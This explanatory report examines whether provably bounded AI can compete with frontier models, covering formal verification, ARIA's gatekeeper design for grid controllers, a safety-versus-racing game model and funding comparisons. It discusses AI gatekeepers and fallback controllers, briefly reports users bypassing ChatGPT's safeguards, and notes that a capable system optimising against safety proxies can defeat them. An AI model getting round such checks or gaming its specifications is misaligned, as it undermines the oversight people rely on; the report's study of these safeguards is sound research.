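# Can Provably Bounded AI Compete with General-Purpose Frontier AI?

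## What is provably bounded AI, and what does it compete with?

Provably bounded AI is AI that comes with a mathematical proof that its behaviour stays within stated limits. The proof always depends on a model, a mathematical description of the machine the system runs on or of the part of the world it acts in. For example, a controller for a power network might come with a proof that the voltage never leaves its permitted range if the engineers' model of the network is right. Most AI in use today has no such proof. The best-known products run on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models available at a given time, and their developers judge safety mainly by testing. Some researchers want powerful AI to act in the world only inside systems with proven limits. Whether that happens depends partly on whether buyers would choose such systems when they can already get a frontier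 model for almost any task.

### Proofs and tests

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets its specification, a precise statement of what it must or must not do, in every case the model covers. Take a short program that computes the absolute value of a whole number x. It returns −x if x is negative and x otherwise. The specification is that the output is never negative. Suppose the program stores numbers in 32 bits, so that x can range from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647. In a language such as Java, the program fails on the lowest value, because 2,147,483,648 is too large to store and the negation gives the same negative number back. A million random tests have only about a one in 4,300 chance of hitting that input, since x can take 4,294,967,296 values.

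Trying to prove the specification exposes the bug immediately. If x is zero or more, the output is x, so the specification holds. If x is negative, the output is −x, which is positive if it fits in 32 bits, and for exactly one value of x it does not. If the programmer widens x to 64 bits before negating it, the same two-case argument covers all four billion inputs. Testing all four billion would also be feasible, but a program with two such inputs has about 1.8 × 10^19 combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion tests a second.

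A proof can mislead too. A mathematician who reasoned about ordinary whole numbers, which have no largest member, would prove the original program correct with a valid argument, because the error would be in the model. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a statement of research priorities from a conference of more than 100 participants, describes formal verification as a 100% guarantee "given specified assumptions", so the guarantee depends on those assumptions being true. The trusted base is everything that must be right for a proof to mean anything: the specification, the models, the assumptions and the proof checker, a small program that accepts a proof only if every step is valid.

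Finding a proof can take great ingenuity, but checking one is mechanical. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* that a few hundred lines of human-written code are enough for a checker. An AI system that nobody trusts or understands can therefore search for the proof. People still have to read the specification and the assumptions, and in *Safeguarded AI*, a research plan of May 2026, Ammann expects the burden of trust to fall increasingly on these as the search for proofs scales up.

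### The three parts of guaranteed-safe AI

The absolute-value program needs hardly any model of the world. A system that controls machinery does, because "safe" then refers to what happens after the system has produced its output. Dalrymple and colleagues gave the name guaranteed-safe AI to a family of approaches that combine three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system affects its environment;
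- a safety specification, which states in the terms of that model which effects are acceptable;
- a verifier, which supplies a quantitative guarantee that the system meets the specification relative to the world model.

Their definition adds two conditions. The specification should encode the risks society is prepared to accept, ideally after collective deliberation. The world model should cover every future effect of the system that bears on the specification, and err towards caution where it cannot be exact.

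The guarantee can allow some risk. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers on a scale from 0 to 10, with improvised tests near the bottom and a sound upper limit on the probability of failure at level 9. They count only levels 8 and above as strong. Uncertainty about the world model also weakens the guarantee. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, then a system proved safe for n steps will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. If ε is one in 10,000, the guarantee falls to about 90% after a thousand steps. This is one reason to deploy such a system for a limited period and verify it again before renewing.

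### A gatekeeper on an electricity grid

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funder of high-risk research, built a programme on this idea. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the programme's first thesis, proposed a "gatekeeper", a safeguard that lets an AI system act only after a check that its actions meet the specification. Electricity grids were among the candidate applications, and *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025) described how the workflow would run there.

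Engineers, with AI assistance, first write a mathematical model of the grid that covers its physical constraints and how supply, demand and storage interact. They then set limits the grid must always meet, such as a minimum voltage or a minimum number of minutes of backup power. Developers adapt a frontier model into a narrow controller for that one grid, in a form suited to verification. An AI system searches for a proof that the controller respects the limits under all the conditions in the model, and a separate proof checker examines the result. The operator deploys the controller only if the proof passes.

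Monitoring continues after that, because the proof holds only while the grid resembles the model. A controller that runs into problems cannot simply shut down, just as a self-driving car cannot switch itself off on a motorway. The 2024 thesis therefore called for a backup controller that performs less well but meets the specification in a wider range of situations.

Damare, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *A Barrier Certificate-based Simplex Architecture with Application to Microgrids*, built a small version of the fallback mechanism. A microgrid is a local network of energy sources and loads that can run with or without the main grid. In their simulation, a neural network trained by trial and error controls the voltage at a solar inverter, and nobody has proved anything about that network. The proof concerns the backup, a simple proportional controller of a type long familiar in power engineering.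 It rests on a barrier certificate, a function h of the grid's state that is negative in every unsafe state and zero or positive everywhere else. While the backup is in charge, h also satisfies

dh/dt + σ(h) ≥ 0,

where σ is an increasing function that equals zero when h does. So h may fall while it is well above zero, but it cannot fall through zero, and a grid that starts on the safe side of the barrier stays there.

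At each time step, the software decides whether the backup should take over. It takes the neural network's proposed action, estimates the value h would have one step later, and subtracts the largest error the estimate could contain. If the result is zero or less, the backup takes control. The backup also takes control if the grid is so close to the edge of its operating range that the error limit might not hold. Control returns to the neural network once h is large compared with how fast it is changing. Damare and colleagues proved that a system which starts in a recoverable state stays safe under this rule whatever the neural network proposes, and in simulation it stayed safe even when they attacked the network.

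The design avoids the need for the hardest proof, which is about the neural network itself, but whenever the rule is triggered, the grid performs only as well as the backup. The microgrids were also small, with at most three energy sources, while a national grid has thousands.

### Calling a frontier model directly

A company that uses a frontier model skips nearly all of this, including writing a world model and a specification. It sends a request through the developer's API (an interface through which other software uses a system) and receives an answer. The same model can draft a contract and debug a program. ARIA originally aimed to offer a "deployment API" with far less risk than the "general-purpose chat API", according to its *Safeguarded AI* programme page.

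Evidence that a frontier model is safe comes mostly from evaluations, which test it on a fixed set of questions, and from red-teaming, in which skilled users try to provoke unsafe output. Dalrymple objects that these tests can reveal problems, but passing them is little evidence that the model is safe on other prompts. Users also build models into larger software, which creates many more untested conditions. Dalrymple and colleagues cite ChatGPT, which was evaluated for months before its release, yet users bypassed its safeguards within a day.

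The objection is sound, but no general-purpose assistant with proven bounds exists. To prove that a chatbot never gives harmful advice, someone would have to define harm formally and model how each piece of advice affects a reader's life. Song and colleagues judged in 2025 that existing methods could not give strong assurances about the behaviour of frontier systems. Provably bounded AI therefore competes with general-purpose AI only on tasks that someone can model.

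Provably bounded AI can also use frontier models as components. Dalrymple's gatekeeper uses adapted frontier models to write the world model, to search for proofs and as the basis for the controller. A better frontier model is therefore both a stronger rival and a better tool for verification. The call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2024) describes verified software as a reduced version of the gatekeeper, with the world model implicit in the logic of the specification. Verified software has a much longer record than verified AI, and it supplies much of the evidence on cost.

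### Overhead, safety tax and three contests

Verification overhead is the extra money, human time, computing and lost performance that proving a system safe requires. The safety tax is the share of value or performance a user gives up by choosing the safer design over the unconstrained one. Dalrymple puts the annual cost of balancing supply and demand on Britain's grid at over £3 billion. Suppose, for illustration, that an unconstrained AI controller would save £300 million of that each year, while a verified one would save £270 million and cost an extra £15 million a year to model, prove and monitor. The overhead would be £30 million in lost savings plus the £15 million, or £45 million a year. The safety tax would be 15%, because £45 million is 15% of the £300 million the unconstrained controller would save.

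Researchers disagree about how large the tax is in practice. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that developers can spread much of the cost over time. A thorough set of tests presumably has to be repeated for every new AI system, whereas a good specification and a scalable method of proof would serve for many. Kolly and Segerie expected a high tax in *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, which explains an earlier and more ambitious version of Dalrymple's plan ("davidad" is his nickname). They expected that training would be slow and expensive, and that the major laboratories would have to stop building larger models for at least a year. The argument about spreading costs looks strongest within a single domain, because a model of the British grid is of little use to a hospital. Even for the grid, someone has to update the model as households install solar panels.

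How much performance a verified system can lose to its proof and still compete also depends on what the buyer would otherwise use. Grid operators today keep backup plants running at part capacity because they cannot tell exactly how close they are to a blackout. The University of Oxford's *SAGEflex* project, part of ARIA's programme, attributes the absence of AI control in the industry to the lack of safety guarantees. The project has an interest in this explanation, but if it is right, a verified controller's main competitor on the grid is a cautious human operator with rule-based automation. The controller could then lose a good deal of performance to its proof and still be the better choice. It could lose much less in an office where staff already use a frontier model.

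Provably bounded AI has to compete on usefulness, speed and investment. Usefulness is the value a verified system delivers compared with its rivals; the 2024 thesis set the bar at more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value. Speed covers both the years of research needed before the method works and the time it takes to redo a proof when the system or its surroundings change. Investment is the money and skilled labour that each side attracts. Success in one does not secure the others, since a useful system can arrive after buyers have settled on something else. Failure in one does tend to spread to the others, and low expectations of usefulness and speed were holding down the investment that might have improved both. Dalrymple observed in 2024 that very little research went into quantitative guarantees because people commonly thought them impossible, or too slow and of too little value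 compared with frontier models.

### ARIA's three sceptical claims

ARIA designed the programme to test those expectations. The 2024 thesis set out three sceptical claims and paired each with a demonstration meant to refute it. The second and third claims each start from the assumption that the previous one has been refuted.

The most basic claim is that nobody can formally specify what it means for a system to be safe in the real world. ARIA planned to answer this with a software tool that would let experts who are not mathematicians write models and specifications of things like power grids and epidemics. There is some hope because a specification can be sufficient without being complete. Kolly and Segerie report Dalrymple's example that one can protect a listener's hearing without a theory of music by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that such proxies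 are less dependable when a capable system optimises against them, because a measure that tracks harm in normal conditions may then stop doing so.

The sceptic's next claim is that, even if specification is possible, training an AI system that provably meets the specification "wouldn't be economically competitive". To answer this, ARIA wanted a learned controller for a complex system, in simulation, with proven limits on the probability of failure. The controller had to beat uncertified ones in performance and in resilience to adverse events.

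The last claim is that even if such systems existed, "no one would really use them", because the economy would adopt mainstream AI instead. The test was whether an organisation keeps a verified system running in production. ARIA's August 2024 call for proposals instead described the claim as the view that guaranteed-safe AI adds no economic value beyond mainstream AI. The two versions differ because a product can add value and still find no buyers, for example when the operator pays for the proof but the public gets most of the safety benefit. Only actual use would refute the original version.

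ARIA's criteria for choosing test domains favoured the gatekeeper. The agency looked for problems that science already understands, that are predictable in principle, that have an existing method to compare against, and where unreliability keeps ordinary AI out. That is a reasonable way to pick a first demonstration, but success on a power grid would be weak evidence about open-ended work, where nobody has a world model and unreliability doesn't keep frontier models out. ARIA changed course before it could carry out the demonstrations of competitive training and real-world adoption as planned.

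## How much value must a safe design deliver before rivals would choose it?

The threshold of 5% of unconstrained AI's value comes from a small game-theoretic model in an appendix to ARIA's 2024 thesis. Dalrymple used it to work out when two rivals would both voluntarily choose a safe route to powerful AI. He found that they could if the route took less than 15 years and met the 5% threshold in the meantime. The appendix gives every formula and parameter, and repeating the arithmetic shows that the 5% matters much less than the number of years, and that the agreement holds only if both rivals think mainstream AI is very dangerous.

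### The rules of the game

Each of the two players chooses once between "safe" and "mainstream". "Safe" means committing to use superhuman AI only inside systems with quantitative safety guarantees until the period of acute danger from AI is over. "Mainstream" means developing AI without that constraint. Dalrymple calls the two sides "strategic players", which could mean companies or states.

The outcome then depends on who wins the race, whether the resulting AI has a safe or a mainstream design, and whether there is an accident. An accident here means a catastrophe so bad that nothing else about the outcome matters. Dalrymple values an accident at 0 for both players, and winning with a mainstream AI that causes no accident at 1. The scale is arbitrary, because only the relative values affect what a player should do.

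The other assumptions supply the odds and the values in between:

- A mainstream design causes an accident with probability 50%, and a safe design with probability 0.6%.
- Players who make the same choice have equal chances of winning. A safe player has only a 5% chance against a mainstream one.
- If both players choose safe, or if a lone safe player wins, the world gets the safe design. If a mainstream player wins, it gets the mainstream design.
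- A player who loses to a mainstream AI that causes no accident keeps a fraction β of the winner's value, and β is 10%.
- A player who loses to a safe design keeps at least 99% of the winner's value, because Dalrymple expects such a design to serve many parties.
- A safe design that causes no accident delivers a fraction α of the value that a mainstream design would have delivered.

The 50% is what Dalrymple calls the "minimally confident" figure, not a forecast. If an accident is either certain or impossible, an estimate of 50% is wrong by 50 percentage points, while any other estimate could be wrong by more. That is a defensible way to express ignorance, but a great deal depends on the number.

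### From annual returns to α

Dalrymple assumes that the safe design earns a share α0 of unconstrained value in each of the first T years and the full amount after that. The reasoning is that by then the safe systems will have made the world resilient enough to rogue AI that people can release unconstrained AI without much danger.

Value that arrives later counts for less. Dalrymple multiplies it by γ for each year of delay, where γ = 1/1.0533. The 5.33% was the US federal funds rate, at which banks lend to each other overnight, when he wrote the thesis. If mainstream AI would produce the same value every year for ever, a share 1 − γ^T of the discounted total falls in the first T years and a share γ^T falls afterwards. The safe design earns α0 of the first part and all of the second, so

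α = α0(1 − γ^T) + γ^T.

In Dalrymple's main case, which he labels "Reality after a successful programme", T is 10 years and α0 is 16.9%. Ten years of discounting gives γ^10 = 0.595, and therefore

α = 0.169 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.068 + 0.595 = 0.663.

About nine-tenths of α comes from the years after the tenth, when the safe design has no handicap left.

### The payoffs

There are four expected values to compute, one for each combination of choices.

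If both players choose safe, they avoid an accident with probability 0.994. Each has an even chance of getting α or 99% of α. With α = 0.663, each player's expected value is 0.994 × 0.995 × 0.663 = 0.656.

A mainstream player facing a safe one wins 95% of the time and then avoids an accident half the time, which contributes 0.95 × 0.5 = 0.475. The rival's safe design wins the other 5% of the time and shares nearly everything, which adds 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.99 × 0.663 = 0.033, for a total of 0.508.

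The safe player in that match gets 0.05 × 0.994 × 0.663 = 0.033 from its rare wins. When it loses, it keeps a tenth of the winner's value if there is no accident, which adds 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.0475, for a total of 0.080.

If both choose mainstream, each gets 0.5 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.275. To two decimal places, these are the figures that Dalrymple gives:

| | Rival chooses safe | Rival chooses mainstream |
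|---|---|---|
| Player chooses safe | 0.66 | 0.08 |
| Player chooses mainstream | 0.51 | 0.28 |

### Stag hunt, prisoner's dilemma and deadlock

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Cooperation, Conflict, and Transformative Artificial Intelligence* defines a Nash equilibrium as a set of choices from which no player can benefit by deviating alone. This table has two equilibria. If both players choose safe, a player who switches to mainstream lowers their own payoff from 0.66 to 0.51. If both choose mainstream, a player who switches to safe lowers it from 0.28 to 0.08. Either situation can therefore persist, although both players prefer the one where both choose safe.

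Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together or a rabbit each alone. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum essay, contrasts the stag hunt with the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by defecting whatever the other does. Mutual defection is therefore the only equilibrium in a prisoner's dilemma, even though both players would prefer mutual cooperation. In a deadlock, each player also does better by defecting, but both prefer mutual defection to mutual cooperation, so they have nothing to negotiate about.

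The difference affects what kind of agreement could work. In a stag hunt, a player who trusts its rival to act safely wants to do the same, so inspections that let each side see what the other is doing might be enough. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player gains by breaking the agreement even if it is sure the other will comply, so someone has to penalize violations.

Writers disagree about which game an AI race resembles. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) represents the pro-racing view as a prisoner's dilemma, but argues that racing is against a player's own interest. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026), which models two states choosing between racing and pausing, credits Katzke and Futerman, and Young, with the argument that the race is a trust dilemma, or stag hunt. Dalrymple's model can produce either game, depending on the numbers used. This makes it more useful than a table that starts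 from a fixed ranking of outcomes, because people who disagree about the game can look for the quantity they disagree about.

A stag hunt can still end badly. Suppose a player thinks the rival will choose safe with probability p. Choosing safe is better on average if

0.656p + 0.080(1 − p) > 0.508p + 0.275(1 − p),

which means that p must be above 57%. A player who has no idea what the rival will do, and so puts p at 50%, should choose mainstream. Much of the problem is the low value of β, since being the only safe player is nearly worthless when the loser keeps a tenth of the winner's value. If the loser kept half, 41% confidence would be enough.

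### How much work does the 5% do?

Mutual safety is an equilibrium only if neither player gains by switching to mainstream. With α left as an unknown, the payoff from staying safe is 0.989α and the payoff from switching is 0.475 + 0.049α. Staying safe is at least as good if

0.940α ≥ 0.475, or α ≥ 0.5054.

A player who switches from the safe design to mainstream AI will almost certainly win the race, and will then have a 50% chance of avoiding an accident. To meet the threshold, the safe design therefore has to preserve roughly 50% of the value. The threshold doesn't depend on β, because a mainstream player whose rival is safe can never lose to a mainstream AI.

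The boundary with deadlock is lower. Both players prefer mutual safety to mutual mainstream if 0.989α is more than 0.275, which means α must exceed 0.278. The game is a prisoner's dilemma when α is between 0.278 and 0.505.

These boundaries give the longest transition that the agreement can survive. Rearranging the formula for α, the limit comes when

γ^T = (0.5054 − α0)/(1 − α0).

If the safe design earns nothing during the transition, the right-hand side is 0.5054 and T is 13.1 years. If it earns 5%, the right-hand side falls to 0.479 and T rises to 14.2 years. Reaching the 5% bar therefore adds about one year to T.

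Dalrymple marked three points on a chart of the game: current perception, perception after a successful programme, and the reality after such a programme. The third point is the main case above. The table below compares all three with a few variations.

| Case | T (years) | α0 | α | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current perception | 30 | 3% | 0.23 | Deadlock |
| Current perception with α0 doubled | 30 | 6% | 0.26 | Deadlock |
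| Current perception with T cut to 13 | 13 | 3% | 0.52 | Stag hunt |
| Perception after a successful programme | 13 | 6% | 0.54 | Stag hunt |
| The thesis's two limits together | 15 | 5% | 0.49 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| No value during the transition | 10 | 0% | 0.59 | Stag hunt |
| Reality after a successful programme | 10 | 16.9% | 0.66 | Stag hunt |

Cutting the transition from 30 years to 13 is enough on its own to get the players out of deadlock, but doubling the safe design's economic value is not. A safe design that earned nothing for ten years would still pass the test.

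The thesis's limits of 15 years and 5% are not quite sufficient together in Dalrymple's model, where a player gets 0.481 by staying safe and 0.499 by switching. A 15-year transition needs an α0 of at least 8.6%, and a design that delivers only 5% has to finish within just over 14 years. The discrepancy is small, and Dalrymple offered the limits as part of an aspiration.

A more serious difficulty is that the argument depends mostly on the assumption that the safe design recovers full value after year T. If the handicap never ended, α would equal α0, and the safe design would have to earn 50.5% of unconstrained value instead of 5%. If earnings recovered only partly after ten years, they would have to reach at least 73% of the unconstrained level in the main case. Recovery depends on whether safe systems can protect the world against dangerous AI within the allotted time, which is far more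 ambitious than running a power grid, and has little to do with how well a verified controller performs.

The formula works against the safe design by assuming, for simplicity, that unconstrained AI is equally valuable every year, although its value would presumably grow. If that value grew by 3% a year, later years would weigh more heavily, and α in the main case would rise from 0.66 to 0.83. However, the formula also ignores that a mainstream player might use early profits to increase its lead.

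### The "95% safety tax"

A reader objected to the low bar soon after publication, in the comments on *Davidad's Provably Safe AI Architecture*, a February 2024 forum post that presented the thesis. The reader doubted that a "95% safety tax" would tempt anyone and thought the plan would probably need worldwide enforcement to stop bad actors from relaxing the constraints. Another reader replied that the 5% seemed to apply only until the acute risk period ended.

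The reply is right about the formula. With a ten-year transition and an α0 of 5%, α is 0.05 × 0.405 + 0.595 = 0.615. The safety tax is 95% of the value during the transition but about 38% of total discounted value.

A weaker version of the objection still holds. Discounting lets a gain in year 11 offset a loss this year, as if a player could borrow against the recovery. A company that earned a twentieth of its rivals' revenue for ten years might not last until the recovery, and its investors would have to trust that it was coming. The reader's point about enforcement is also correct wherever the game is a prisoner's dilemma, including the corner at 15 years and 5%.

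### How impatient and how worried are the players?

The main case passes the test with some room to spare, since its α is 0.66 and the threshold is 0.505. How much room depends on two of the less certain inputs, and the first is the discount rate. With α0 at 16.9% and T at 10, the equilibrium requires

γ^10 ≥ (0.5054 − 0.169)/(1 − 0.169) = 0.405.

The tenth root of 1/0.405 is 1.095, so the annual discount rate can be at most about 9.5%. That is well above the 5.33% return on an overnight loan to a bank, but investors generally want a much better return than that from a risky technology company. A government that cares about the distant future might use a far lower rate, so mutual safety is easier to sustain between patient states than between companies under pressure from their investors.

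The other input is the risk of an accident with mainstream AI. Call it q. A player who switches from mutual safety gets 0.95(1 − q) from winning, plus the same small amount as before when the safe rival wins. With α at 0.663, the condition becomes

0.940 × 0.663 ≥ 0.95(1 − q).

The left-hand side is 0.623, so 1 − q can be at most 0.656, and the risk q must be at least 34%. If the players believe the risk is lower, the stag hunt turns back into a prisoner's dilemma. Their beliefs matter more than the true risk, and both players must believe the risk is at least 34%, because a single player who believed it was lower would gain by switching.

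Dalrymple also tested this input, but with a discount rate of 1%, which he associates with the distant future. At that rate and with nearly the same α0, α is 0.92 and the players need to believe in an accident risk of only about 9%. If they believe the risk is above roughly 90%, there is no conflict, since a player would choose safe even against a mainstream rival. So a patient player can cooperate while only mildly worried about accidents, but a player who uses a market interest rate has to be very worried.

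Dalrymple has become less worried. A July 2026 podcast interview, The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, gave his estimate of the chance of AI doom as 5%. That estimate covers the whole future with whatever precautions people take, whereas q is the risk if a mainstream design wins. If the players also put q at 5%, α would have to be at least 0.96. With the original discount rate and a ten-year transition, the safe design would then have to earn about 90% of unconstrained value from the start. In this model, someone who thinks mainstream AI will probably turn out fine has little reason to give up much value for safety.

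### More players, gradual choices and customers

Frontier AI has more than two developers, and trust is harder with more players. As a rough illustration, keep the payoffs as they are and suppose that one mainstream rival is enough to ruin the agreement. With one rival, a player needs 57% confidence that the rival will be safe. With three rivals who decide independently, it needs about 83% confidence in each, because 0.83 cubed is about 0.57. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) uses a different race game, which allows any number of companies. The companies split a benefit in each round according to their speed, and safe companies also lose a fixed amount, so each additional unsafe company reduces what the safe ones earn. The practical obstacle is getting so many parties to expect each other to be safe, and by May 2026 Ammann considered a timely international consensus on gatekeepers less likely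 than ARIA had at the start.

Developers can also slow down partially, and respond when they see a rival speed up. In September 2026, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, called for "pacing the frontier", which means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety research can catch up. The leaders of several competitors soon expressed support. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this choice. At every moment, two firms each choose how fast to develop AI, from zero to a maximum speed, while safety knowledge advances at a constant rate. Once the leading firm's capabilities exceed what safety knowledge can handle, a disaster could end both firms' profits, and the risk may grow as the gap widens.

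In the pacing strategy, a firm that is behind always races to catch up. A firm that is ahead runs until it is a chosen distance beyond the safety line, then waits. When the firms are level and on the line, they advance together as fast as safety knowledge grows.

Fudenberg and Koh found the same general pattern as in Dalrymple's table. Between racing and pacing, only racing is an equilibrium when risk is low, both are at intermediate risk, as in a stag hunt, and only pacing is when risk is high. This is good evidence that the stag hunt doesn't depend on limiting the players to one all-or-nothing choice. A lower discount rate and faster safety progress both favour pacing, but racing can still be an equilibrium when safety progresses almost as fast as the firms can develop AI. Secrecy makes things worse, because a firm that can temporarily hide its newest capabilities can build a larger lead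 before its rival reacts. However, the firms in this model choose only their speed and cannot switch to a verified design that earns less, so the results don't establish how large a safety tax rivals would tolerate.

Real people may also respond more to a rival's last move than to the size of the risk. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had pairs of participants choose repeatedly between safe and unsafe development. An unsafe choice moved a participant forward 1.5 steps instead of 1 and paid more in that round. It also raised the participant's chance of a setback after winning or tying, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Participants in the 60% and 90% groups made unsafe choices about equally often. The best predictor of an unsafe choice was that the opponent had just made one, and participants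 who had fallen behind tended to take more risks.

The setback in the experiment hurt only the person who took the risk, unlike an accident that destroys everything for everyone. Even so, the result fits poorly with a model in which a small change in accident risk can change which game developers are playing. If developers mostly copy what their rivals did last, reassuring them about their rivals would achieve more than convincing them that the danger is 50% rather than 30%.

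A player could also pay the safety tax on only part of its work. *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, a forum post, proposes using expensive, highly safe systems only for tasks that carry catastrophic risk, fewer than 1% of the total. If those systems cost ten times as much to run and handled 1% of tasks, the total cost would rise by only 9%. That would be far easier for rivals to accept than years at 5% of normal earnings. But the approach depends on recognising the dangerous tasks in advance, and a general-purpose system might cause serious harm during a task that looked routine.

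The model leaves out customers, although most of the value that a safe design earns during the transition would have to come from them. Elsewhere in the thesis, Dalrymple acknowledges that a system's safety does not matter "unless it is an acceptable substitute for less safe alternatives". The model's two players choose safe because switching would expose them to a 50% chance of losing everything. A hospital buying a scheduling system has no such reason, since its purchase hardly changes the chance of a global catastrophe. It will compare price and performance, and a product with 5% of its rival's value will not sell, whatever the developers have agreed among themselves. In some markets, leaving out customers makes verified AI look worse than it is. Dalrymple caps α at 1, so a safe design can never be worth more than a mainstream one in the model, but it could be worth much more on a power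 grid whose operators refuse to install a controller without a guarantee.

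## How do funding and talent for guaranteed-safe AI compare with frontier spending?

Dalrymple's model gives a lone safe developer a 5% chance of winning a race against a mainstream one, and the difference in budgets helps explain why that chance is so low. ARIA committed £59 million to *Safeguarded AI* over about three and a half years, or roughly $22 million a year at $1.33 to the pound. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic spent that much on computing every five hours. This comparison overstates the disadvantage in research, because a verification team can use frontier models without paying to train them, but it more accurately reflects the disadvantage in competing for staff and customers.

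### Money for bounding AI

Dalrymple's ARIA programme began in mid-2024 and ends in December 2027. In June 2025, it offered by far its largest planned award, £18 million or 31% of the total, to a single non-profit that would handle the machine learning in 2026 and 2027. Applicants had to raise at least £3.6 million more from other funders. ARIA later cancelled the award.

Under that plan, the remaining £41 million had to cover the mathematical languages for writing world models and specifications, the software to implement those languages, governance research, and applications. The web page for Dalrymple's programme lists 22 theory projects, most of them at universities. The University of Oxford's *Oxford researchers awarded ARIA funding to develop safety-first AI* reports nine applications teams, working on sectors such as infrastructure, healthcare and manufacturing. Even if those 31 projects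 had received the whole £41 million, they would have averaged only £1.3 million each.

Some of the £59 million now goes to work other than bounding AI, so counting all of it overstates that side of the comparison. In 2026, Dalrymple's programme opened a cybersecurity call for teams to build security-critical software with machine-checked proofs of its key properties. The teams work in eight-week sprints, and a separate partner attacks each verified system. AI is a tool for writing the proofs, and the finished software need not contain any AI. ARIA expects to fund only a few projects this way and may make no awards in a given quarter.

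Charities fund some of the other work. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning and one of Dalrymple's co-authors on *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, launched the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 with about $30 million in donations. LawZero wants to build an AI that estimates how likely a proposed action is to cause harm, so that a safeguard can block dangerous actions. This design resembles a gatekeeper, although an estimated probability is weaker than a proven limit. In 2023, the US National Science Foundation and charitable partners, including Open Philanthropy, offered up to $20 million for research on the safety of learning systems.

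### Money for proving software correct

Private investors have put more into automated proof than these funders have put into bounding AI. &Truth, founded in early 2026, raised $70 million in its seed round, nearly as much as ARIA's entire $78 million programme (Kim, 2026, *&Truth Raises $70 Million to Automate Formal Software Verification*). The company is developing tools that check code against formal requirements and produce proofs that others can inspect.

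Two other companies started with mathematics. Harmonic had raised $295 million by November 2025, and Axiom raised $64 million in its first round that year. Both build AI that writes proofs a computer can check, a skill that also applies to software.

Sequent, a London company that raised $2.2 million in November 2026, is at the small end of the funding range. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic's Series A lead investor, Jaan Tallinn, backs Sequent*, reports that Sequent's first paying customer is Curve, a cryptocurrency exchange. Curve had good reason to buy because in 2023 attackers exploited a flaw in a compiler, the program that turns source code into machine instructions, and drained more than $60 million from Curve and other projects. Sequent has since proved that no user of one type of Curve pool can take more than a set limit from depositors.

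Together, the four companies have raised about $431 million, more than three times the $128 million from ARIA, LawZero's first donors and the National Science Foundation's scheme. Their product is easier to sell. Sequent could prove something useful about Curve's code without modeling a power grid or a patient, and a customer that has lost millions to a bug can judge what a proof is worth. The funding is good evidence that investors see a market for proof, but much weaker evidence that anyone would pay for a proven limit on an AI controller.

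### What the frontier companies spend

Anthropic's accounts became public in October 2026, when it filed to sell shares. Computing, its largest operating expense, cost $5.6 billion in the second quarter (Forlini, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*, 2026). The total for the first half of the year was $8.9 billion, up from $2.3 billion a year earlier (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense*, 2026).

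Anthropic's computing costs rose again in the third quarter, when they took up 58% of revenue, according to *Anthropic compute costs climb as Broadcom backstops a $63bn chip deal* (Dina, 2026). Revenue was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). Anthropic therefore spent about $9.9 billion on computing in three months, and would spend about $39 billion a year at that rate.

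Part of this spending pays for answering customers' requests rather than for research. Downing (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, reports that most of the first-half spending went to research and development and less than a third to serving customers. If "most" means at least half, Anthropic was spending on research computing at an annual rate of at least $8.9 billion, which is the better figure to compare with a research programme.

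OpenAI spent $19.2 billion on research and development in 2025, up from $7.8 billion in 2024, according to audited accounts reported in *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026). OpenAI paid Microsoft $10.6 billion for research in 2025, which Zitron believes was most likely for training models.

Google's AI spending is harder to isolate. Its parent company, Alphabet, spent about $61 billion on research and development in 2025, but that figure also includes work on phones, maps and self-driving cars. In February 2026, Alphabet expected capital spending of $175–185 billion that year, mostly on data centres and the computers in them. Amazon expected capital spending of about $200 billion across its whole business.

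The table shows funding for guaranteed-safe AI and frontier spending in dollars. The last column divides each amount by ARIA's average yearly budget of $22.4 million. Funding rounds and grants are one-off sums that may last several years, while the frontier figures are for a single year.

| Purpose | Funder or company | Period | Amount | Multiple of ARIA's yearly budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounding AI, with some software | ARIA, whole programme | Mid-2024 to end of 2027 | $78 million | 3.5 |
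| Bounding AI | ARIA's cancelled machine-learning award (part of the row above) | Planned for 2026–27 | $24 million | 1.1 |
| Bounding AI | LawZero, first donations | June 2025 | $30 million | 1.3 |
| Safety of learning systems | National Science Foundation and partners | From 2023 | Up to $20 million | 0.9 |
| Proof of software | &Truth, seed round | October 2026 | $70 million | 3.1 |
| Proof of software | Sequent, pre-seed round | November 2026 | $2.2 million | 0.1 |
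| Proof in mathematics and software | Harmonic, all rounds | To November 2025 | $295 million | 13 |
| Proof in mathematics and software | Axiom, first round | 2025 | $64 million | 2.9 |
| Frontier research computing | Anthropic | First half of 2026, as a yearly rate | At least $8.9 billion | At least 400 |
| Frontier research and development | OpenAI | 2025 | $19.2 billion | 860 |
| All computing | Anthropic | Third quarter of 2026, as a yearly rate | $39 billion | 1,760 |
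| All research and development | Alphabet | 2025 | About $61 billion | 2,700 |
| Capital spending | Alphabet and Amazon | 2026 plans | About $380 billion | 17,000 |

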